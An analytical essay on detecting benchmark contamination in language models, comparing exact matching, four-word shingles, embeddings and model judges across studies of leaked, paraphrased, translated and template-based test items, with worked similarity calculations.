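ERNIE followed the order of the test set in OpenBookQA, as it had in HumanEval. After answering one question, it wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched completely, including the options and answers. The order is also evidence of contamination, because a model could not learn it from scattered copies of single questions on the web. In GSM8K, ERNIE also wrote out worked solutions, although the strictest level requires only the final number.

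PIQA shows why the stricter levels matter. All four models generated some of its questions, but none reproduced a question together with its two proposed solutions. Because the questions are short practical goals, the matches at the first level could easily be coincidental.

The DROP matches also look weak, although the paper does not single them out. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and two solved examples in the printed prompt share a passage. A model can copy the passage from its prompt and write another obvious question about it, such as how many field goals a team scored. The study excludes questions that appear in the prompt, but apparently not their passages. All four models have similar match rates on DROP, and ERNIE has the lowest, which suggests that the format causes many of the matches.

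The other models provide a rough baseline. If all four models have similar rates on a benchmark, its format may be predictable. A rate of 85.4% for one model and zero for the others needs a different explanation. The comparison would fail if all the models had trained on the same leaked items.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The study's Anti-Hack score is the benchmark score with every matched item marked wrong. If a benchmark has N items, L is the set of matched items and s_i is the model's original score on item i, then

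$$\text{Anti-Hack}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\notin L}s_i$$

The Anti-Hack score counts matched items as failures and keeps them in the total N. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems but wrote out 158 of them, so its score is 6/164, or 3.66%.

ERNIE ranks last at every matching level, but the size of its penalty varies. Its average falls from 85.17 to 68.55 at the strictest level, and would fall to 62.94 if matches didn't need the answer and to 60.93 if the question alone were enough. The variation comes mainly from HumanEval+, which uses HumanEval's problems with more tests and sometimes different reference programs. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions but only 6.1% of the complete items, so its Anti-Hack score there is 1.22 at the loosest level and 78.66 at the strictest.

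The published percentages show how rough this adjustment is, because they also give ERNIE's accuracy on the items that did not match:

| ERNIE on | Items matched | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Score on unmatched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 98.60 | 14.20 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | about 1,056 of 1,319 | 91.21 | 17.21 | about 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 155 of 448 | 59.15 | 32.81 | 50.2 |

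In OpenBookQA, ERNIE answered 71 of the 73 unmatched questions correctly. DeepSeek, which wrote out none of the benchmark, scored 95.80 overall, so ERNIE might have scored well without the leak. In GPQA-Main, however, ERNIE answered 76% of the matched questions correctly and 50.2% of the others, almost the same as DeepSeek's 50.89 on the full set. This suggests that the leak raised ERNIE's GPQA-Main score by around nine points, far less than the 26 points that the Anti-Hack score removes.

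The score on unmatched items is imperfect too, since some of those items may also have leaked and the matched ones may have been easier. A report should give both scores, because the Anti-Hack score is a strict test of whether a model still leads without the matched items, while the score on unmatched items is a better guide to how large the inflation might be.

The averages also include the WinoGrande deductions, although the paper says those matches are not evidence of leakage. These deductions lower each model's average by about half a point, which is a small share of ERNIE's total loss but about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

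### What four-word shingles would add and confuse

A shingle comparison would separate near-copies from unrelated outputs, while exact matching counts both as non-matches. The OpenBookQA output included one item that didn't match completely, which could have been a near-copy, a different question or an item cut off by the output limit. Containment would be close to 1 for a near-copy, low for a different question and in between for a truncated item.

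It would also help with HumanEval+ if the program scores the description and the solution separately. A score of 1 for the description and a low score for the solution would show that the model knew the problem but wrote a different solution. Comparing that solution with HumanEval's own reference solution would probably show where it came from.

However, shingles would also turn some harmless outputs into matches, and WinoGrande's paired sentences, or twins, are the clearest case. These two invented sentences follow the same pattern:

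- Nina gave Olga her thick winter coat because _ was feeling cold.
- Nina gave Olga her thick winter coat because _ was feeling warm.

Olga fills the blank in the first sentence and Nina in the second. If the blank counts as a word, each sentence has nine four-word shingles. The sentences share eight of the ten distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.80. A model that merely repeats the first sentence from its prompt would therefore reach a threshold of 0.8 for the second, without writing the one word that makes it a different item.

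Exact matching avoids this error, but it still counts a twin that the model writes in full. This is quite likely because the first two solved examples in the printed WinoGrande prompt are a pair of twins, and the model can follow the pattern. A four-word threshold would also count every sentence that a model repeated from its prompt, so the rate could rise a lot without any leakage.

One remedy is to remove the prompt's shingles from the comparison. If A is the item's shingle set, B the output's and P the prompt's, the adjusted containment is

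$$C_P=\frac{|(A\cap B)\setminus P|}{|A\setminus P|}$$

For the second coat sentence, only one shingle remains, "_ was feeling warm". One shingle is too few to support any conclusion, so the program should set a minimum number of shingles and return no score when fewer remain. The same adjustment would remove instructions such as "The following is a multiple choice question" and DROP passages that the model copied from its prompt.

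A sensible procedure is to count complete exact matches first, then use shingles to rank the remaining outputs for a human reader. The investigator needs to calibrate the shingle threshold on models or benchmarks where leakage is impossible, and should also record the order of the matched items, which a shingle score ignores.

### When a model completes text that its data lack

Inferring training data from a model's output assumes that the model could not have written a long passage exactly without training on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting passages from the training data and training new models on the rest.

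They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it wrote the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 passages. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch.

When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. They also deleted every 50-token stretch that shared any run of five tokens with a recorded passage. This removed about 31% of the training data, but the new model still completed about 1% of the passages.

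They found no sign that the models had composed these passages creatively. They searched the original data for a few randomly chosen cases and found near-duplicates every time. Many passages came from web templates, such as family-history pages that differ mainly in the surname. After the stricter deletion, more of the remaining passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-deletion experiment on another model, also found that many of the passages a model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

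A four-word shingle comparison would have found many of the near-duplicates that exact deletion missed. Two 50-word passages that differ only in one surname have a Jaccard similarity of 0.84, or 0.59 if the surname appears three times, well apart. The 40% figure is therefore mostly a warning about scans that look for whole passages or very long runs. It is the share of deliberately deleted passages that a new model could still complete, not the share of a model's recited text that is missing from its training data.

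In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make models recite new texts of about 250 tokens without training them on an intact copy. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and fine-tuned existing models on them. Training on short fragments mostly failed, but training on versions with randomly replaced tokens worked well. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters recited the text after training on versions with about half the tokens replaced. Randomly changing the case of letters also generally worked.

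These alterations would not all defeat a shingle test. Lower-casing the text before splitting it into words makes every version with switched upper- and lower-case letters an exact copy again. Random replacement is harder to detect. With half the tokens replaced, a given run of four tokens survives in about one version in 16, so a typical version has a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.03 to the original. Across 2,000 versions, though, each run survives about 125 times, so containment measured against the whole dataset would be close to 1. A developer would therefore need to pool the documents, rather than compare them one at a time, to find the leak.

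A verbatim match in a model's output therefore doesn't quite establish that the exact text was in the training data, because the model may have trained on a near-copy, or on several altered copies that together contain the whole text. Liu's (2025) conference slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, reproduce a draft of the paper that still describes verbatim completion as strong evidence of training on the text, which seems right for long and unpredictable passages.

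Whether a model trained on the test file or on near-copies of its questions usually matters little for judging a benchmark score, since near-copies can inflate the score too. It matters more when an investigator accuses a developer of training on the file itself. In ERNIE's case, the original typing error and the order of the questions suggest a copy of the file, perhaps in another format, and not just scattered near-copies of its questions.

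The developer may correctly report finding no shared 13-word runs even when the model recites the benchmark, because the search can miss altered copies. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers report other measures besides n-gram overlap. When a model recites an item that the search did not find, the developer should search for it again using shorter runs, first in single documents and then across the whole dataset.

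## Copies the test does not see

A model can learn a benchmark question from text that shares few or none of its word runs. Take this invented multiple-choice question, whose answer is C:

A tank holds 240 litres of water and loses 15 litres every hour. How long does it take to empty? A. 12 hours B. 14 hours C. 16 hours D. 18 hours

Four altered copies might turn up in generated text:

- Reordered options: the same question, with the options 16, 12, 18 and 14 hours.
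- Changed numbers: a tank of 360 litres that loses 20 litres every hour, with the options 14, 16, 18 and 20 hours.
- Paraphrase: "Water drains from a full tank at 15 litres an hour. After how many hours will all 240 litres be gone?" The options are unchanged.
- Translation: "Un réservoir contient 240 litres d'eau et perd 15 litres par heure. En combien de temps se vide-t-il ?" The options are in French too.

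The table gives each copy's four-word Jaccard similarity to the original, first for the question alone and then with the options and their letters included:

| Copy | Question alone | Question and options |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered options | 1 | 0.45 |
| Changed numbers | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0.18 |
| Translation | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 would miss all four when the options are included. Scoring the question separately catches the copy with reordered options, but it gives the paraphrase a score of 0, because the paraphrase's 0.18 comes entirely from the options. An unrelated question of the same length with those four options would score about the same. The French version shares "240 litres" and "15 litres" with the English, but no run of four words.

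### Rephrased questions that raise scores

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that copies like these can inflate a score as well as evade a search. They had a language model such as GPT-4 reword benchmark questions, or translate them, and then fine-tuned other models on the results. These are the scores for the 13-billion-parameter models:

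| Benchmark | Before | After training on rephrased items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | – |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the language C) |

One of the rephrased GSM8K questions changes "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and rewords the rest in the same way. A person would recognise the copy at once, but the two versions, each just over 50 words long, share only two of their 97 distinct four-word shingles, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market". Their similarity is therefore 0.02. Any threshold low enough to flag this pair would also flag unrelated questions that share only a stock opening.

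Yang and colleagues also measured how well a search for shared 10-word runs could tell rephrased pairs from random ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, was 0 for both rephrased and translated items. However, their procedure checked each rewrite and replaced any that the check still detected, so the score shows that undetectable paraphrases are easy to make, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would escape. The MMLU models also went through the rephrased test 16 times in training, and a few paraphrases among millions of documents would have a much smaller effect.

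The same study also gives an example of the opposite error, a false match. Two MMLU questions about group theory contain different statements to judge but have identical options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Counting their letters, the options form a 12-word run, so a search for 10-word matches would flag the pair. The questions' Jaccard similarity on four-word shingles is just under 0.2, about the same as for the paraphrased tank question. Shared multiple-choice options can therefore make an unrelated question score as high as a reworded copy.

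Rephrased items also turned up in data that nobody had built to evade a search. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming instructions written by an OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the closest match in it to each of HumanEval's 164 problems, and GPT-4 to judge whether the match was a rephrased version. They identified rephrased versions of 21 problems. One of these tasks is to sum all the numbers from 1 to n. A model could easily produce that task without having seen HumanEval, so the overlap matters for the benchmark score but is weak evidence of where the task came from.

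### Templates with new numbers

Copies with changed numbers are awkward for the test because they keep some of the original wording. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem that closely resembles one in the test set. In both, a person will at a given age be half as old as a second person and twice as old as a third, and the question asks for the sum of the second and third people's current ages. The names, numbers and sentence order differ. The pair's four-word similarity is 0.15, the same as for the phi-1 pair that shared only a definition.

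*SoftMatcha 2* searches for such copies by allowing each word to match a different word of similar meaning. It represents words as lists of numbers and compares the lists. It also allows insertions and deletions, with a smaller penalty for words such as "the" that carry little information. The researchers searched a 1.4-trillion-token web corpus for 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 items, and the softer search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and accepted 29 as copies, of which 18 had small changes such as an added comma and 11 had the same template but different values.

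In one template match, the MATH benchmark question begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11", and the corpus question begins "The sum of two numbers is 139 while their difference is 19". Both ask for the larger number, and the corpus includes a worked solution. A model that learned that solution could apply it to the test question by changing the numbers.

The full pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 on four-word shingles. Removing the numbers before shingling raises it to 0.38, because the remaining differences are "while" for "and" and one missing "the". For the two age problems, the same step raises the score only from 0.15 to 0.18, because the names and pronouns also differ. A second pass without numbers therefore helps with mechanically filled-in templates, but much less once the story has changed.

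The soft search compares words one at a time, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would be unlikely to match a sentence rewritten from scratch. The 29 extra matches it found are lightly altered copies.

### A three-stage audit of physics problems

To find heavier rewrites, developers usually compare embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that the *Nemotron* developers used for their windows. They normally measure how close two embeddings are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Two problems about pulleys can have a high cosine similarity even if they ask different things, so a person or a model then has to read the pairs.

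Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, combined this approach with a shingle test. (This is Shan Yang; Shuo Yang led the 2023 study.) The audit has three stages:

1. Compute the Jaccard similarity of five-word shingles and flag pairs at 0.4 or above.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two problems' embeddings and flag pairs at 0.85 or above.
3. Have a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each pair flagged for its embeddings and decide whether it is a close duplicate or merely on the same topic. A close duplicate can be a paraphrase or the same problem with new numbers.

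Yang ran this on 42,000 physics and chemistry problems from SciInstruct, a public training set, and compared them with six physics benchmarks. The shingle stage flagged nothing. The embedding stage flagged 4,846 pairs, and the judge classed 134 of them (2.8%) as close duplicates.

Small edits can be enough to produce zero matches at a threshold of 0.4. With five-word shingles, replacing three well-separated words in a 30-word problem lowers the score to 0.27. Some of the 134 may have scored just below the threshold, and others may have shared no shingles at all.

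The share of real duplicates depended heavily on the cosine similarity:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs flagged | Judged close duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | 17 | 17 (100%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 127 | 10 (7.9%) |
| 0.87 to 0.90 | 1,159 | 54 (4.7%) |
| 0.85 to 0.87 | 3,543 | 53 (1.5%) |

No embedding threshold works well without the judge. At 0.95, every flagged pair is a real duplicate, but the search finds only 17 of the 134 duplicates. At 0.90, it finds 27 but also flags 117 pairs that only share a topic. Most of the duplicates are in the two lowest similarity bands, and the lowest contains 53, so there are probably more below 0.85, where nobody looked. The count of 134 also depends on the judge. Yang supported it with manual spot checks and left a full comparison with human labels to later work.

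### Why the Jaccard threshold made no difference

In a second audit, Yang took 1,679 problems from a training pool collected for the same project and compared them with a separate set of 500 test problems. The shingle stage flagged 56, or 3.3%. Adding the embedding stage raised the total to 148, or 8.8%. The table shows what happened to the total when either threshold moved:

| Cosine threshold | Jaccard 0.3 | Jaccard 0.4 | Jaccard 0.5 |
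|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 455 | 455 | 455 |
| 0.85 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.90 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

All 56 matches had a Jaccard similarity of exactly 1 and every other problem scored below 0.3, so any threshold from 0.3 to 1 selects the same 56 problems. Yang attributes the gap partly to normalisation, which gave identical shingle sets to copies that differed only in layout, while different problems shared few shingles.

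This stability is specific to the collection, and the QCBench chemistry questions showed the opposite pattern. It is also not evidence that the shingle stage found every copy, because a copied problem with several edits can score below 0.3, in the same range as unrelated problems.

Cosine scores have no such gap. Many physics problems are moderately close in meaning, so lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the flagged share from 4.7% to 27.1%.

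Yang says that the 92 problems flagged only by the embeddings are paraphrases, 23 strong and 69 weak. That goes further than the evidence, because the count of 148, which includes them, comes from the first two stages without the judge. If real duplicates were as rare as in SciInstruct at the same cosine similarities, only about six of the 92 would be genuine. The rate could also be far higher. When Yang cleaned another pool from the project, manual inspection confirmed all 69 records that the embeddings had matched with the benchmark PhyX. The safest reading is that the sample contained 56 verbatim copies and 92 possible paraphrases.

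### Duplicates that nobody copied

A training text can also contain the same task as a benchmark item without deriving from it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The definition includes harder tasks that contain the test task. One of their examples is a commonly written Python function that flattens a nested list and matches a problem in MBPP.

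They searched Olmo 3's published training data. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and all the data used after pretraining, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each item in MBPP and in a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces, they kept the 0.1% of texts with the closest embeddings in each of five datasets. From these they took either the 100 closest or a random 100, and had a Gemini model judge each pair of item and text. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first model accepted.

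Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among the closest matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample and the judge missed some duplicates that human readers had labelled. In the comparison with human labels, which covered 190 pairs, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which the training task contained the test task.

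False alarms, however, inflate the figures. The first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the human readers had rejected. With as many as 500 candidates per problem, even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% after the second check could give about three quarters of the problems at least one false duplicate. The CodeForces result is therefore less certain than it looks. The MBPP result is much more certain, because about 40% of a random sample of its close matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

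Standard filters would have removed hardly any of these texts. MinHash at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, combined with 13-word containment, caught 0.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and none of the MBPP ones. GPT-3's rule of a shared 13-word run caught 6.09% and 0.10%, and all the tested methods together caught 10.87% and 0.57%. Such low rates would be expected if most of the duplicates are independent versions of common tasks, since these need not share long runs of words with the benchmark.

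### What training on semantic duplicates does

An earlier version of the paper, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues' *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), gives detailed results for three benchmarks. MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles. The researchers split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves. Each cell gives the accuracy on the half that the training data covered, followed by the accuracy on the other half:

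| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (whole benchmark) | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Rewritten duplicates, best version | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Texts with close embeddings but a different task (whole benchmark, best result) | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, rewritten duplicates raised scores as much as exact copies did, and they helped just as much with questions that had no duplicate in the training data. The model must have learned something general about solving MuSR stories, since it couldn't have memorised the answers to the half without duplicates. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems, while rewritten ones gave a smaller gain on both halves. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles had almost no effect, and a version that combined three kinds of rewriting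 lowered the score to about 28.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because the gains mostly did not extend to similar benchmarks, but their evidence is mixed. TrueDetective, the comparison benchmark for MuSR, was so hard that the model scored near chance before and after training, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. On HumanEval, the comparison benchmark for MBPP, training on rewritten MBPP duplicates raised the score from 55.3 to 67.0, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. This looks more like ordinary learning about Python.

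At a lower dose, rewritten MuSR stories replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples, with four stories for each of 125 test items. Compared with clean training, this raised Olmo 3's accuracy by 16.9 points on the 125 items and 11.4 points on the other half of MuSR. Two Qwen models gained 13 to 15 points on the 125 items and 10 to 11 on the other half. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 no gain on the other half, so deleting only verbatim copies could leave the more misleading data in place.

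The dose comes from MBPP, where roughly four in 10,000 training texts duplicated any given problem. The researchers found no duplicates in the data they searched for MuSR, so the dose is less natural for that benchmark. The experiment is good evidence that a small share of rewritten items can inflate a score, but it doesn't show that MuSR scores are inflated in this way.

### Synthetic data that only resembles a benchmark

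Generated data can also imitate a benchmark's style and difficulty without copying or paraphrasing any of its items. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues found that such data can raise a benchmark score as much as training on the test set itself (*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, ICML 2026).

They measure the effect with an Inflation Score. It compares a model's accuracy on the benchmark, B, with its accuracy on other questions that require the same abilities, H, and asks how much the added data widened the gap:

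$$\text{Inflation}=(B-H)_{\text{with added data}}-(B-H)_{\text{without it}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60 on the benchmark and 58 on the matched questions, and adding synthetic data raises those scores to 80 and 65. The gap grows from 2 points to 15, so the inflation is 13 points. The other 7 points of the benchmark gain look like real improvement, because the score on the matched questions also rose by 7.

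Thankaraj and colleagues also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. Models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on it, which suggests that they had learned habits tied to GSM8K's usual stories. An audit of 46 public models showed similar patterns. Comparing how texts would change a model's weights detected benchmark-like data better than comparing embeddings did, but still imperfectly.

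### Which misses count as failures

Some of the misses described here are faults in how somebody set up or ran the test. One paraphrase in the physics training set UGPhysics had a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 on five-word shingles and a cosine similarity of 0.91. Yang presents it as a case that needed embeddings, but a Jaccard threshold of 0.3 would also have caught it. A copy with reordered options scores 1 if the program compares the question separately from the options. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items word for word in one of Olmo 3's published training sets, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Searching that training set for shingles from ZebraLogic would have found these copies.

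The Janet paraphrase and the French tank question, by contrast, share so little wording with the originals that no choice of n and threshold would separate them from unrelated text. A low score is correct for these pairs, but a developer would be wrong to report it as proof that the data contain no paraphrases.

Synthetic data that resembles a benchmark may not contain a copy of any individual item, so even a perfect search could find nothing. If a model is trained on such data, the way to find out whether its benchmark score overstates its ability is to test it on new or rewritten questions.

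### Why keep counting word runs

Embeddings and model judges find copies that shingles can't, but they are poor replacements for shingles, first because they require more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end Nvidia processors to compute embeddings for only 1% of the pretraining data. In the SciInstruct audit, the model judge processed about 36 pairs for every duplicate it confirmed. A shingle search can cover a whole corpus on an ordinary workstation.

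Shingle scores are also repeatable. Anyone with the same texts, normalisation and n will always get the same Jaccard similarity. Embedding scores depend on the model used. When Yang compared two embedding models on 14,294 training problems at the same threshold of 0.85, one flagged 763 and the other 514. A judge can return different verdicts on the same pair in different runs, and its developer can withdraw it. Yang therefore recorded the exact version of the judge and published its verdict on every pair.

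A threshold that suits one subject can fail in another. Yang and colleagues found that a cosine threshold of 0.8 might work for MMLU's abstract algebra questions but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. One embedding model they tried had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.99 on rephrased English questions but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A multilingual model did well on the translations but scored only 0.11 on rephrased US history questions. Adding GPT-4 as a judge gave an F1 of at least 0.94 in every case, but half of the pairs in that test were real copies, a far higher share than in a normal search.

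Shingles show which words match, and this is their most practical advantage. A reader can look at a shared run and see whether it is a stock phrase, a quoted passage or half of a test question. A cosine similarity of 0.87 doesn't identify the matching words, so the reader has to compare both texts in full and decide what "the same problem" means.

It makes sense to run the shingle search over everything first and delete the copies it finds, then use embeddings to pick candidates from the rest for a judge. The developer can test these later stages with planted copies too, as with the shingle search, using paraphrases, translations and problems with new numbers. Counting how many reach the judge and how many it accepts shows which stage misses them. The planted set should also include pairs that share only a topic, since a judge that accepts everything would otherwise appear perfect.
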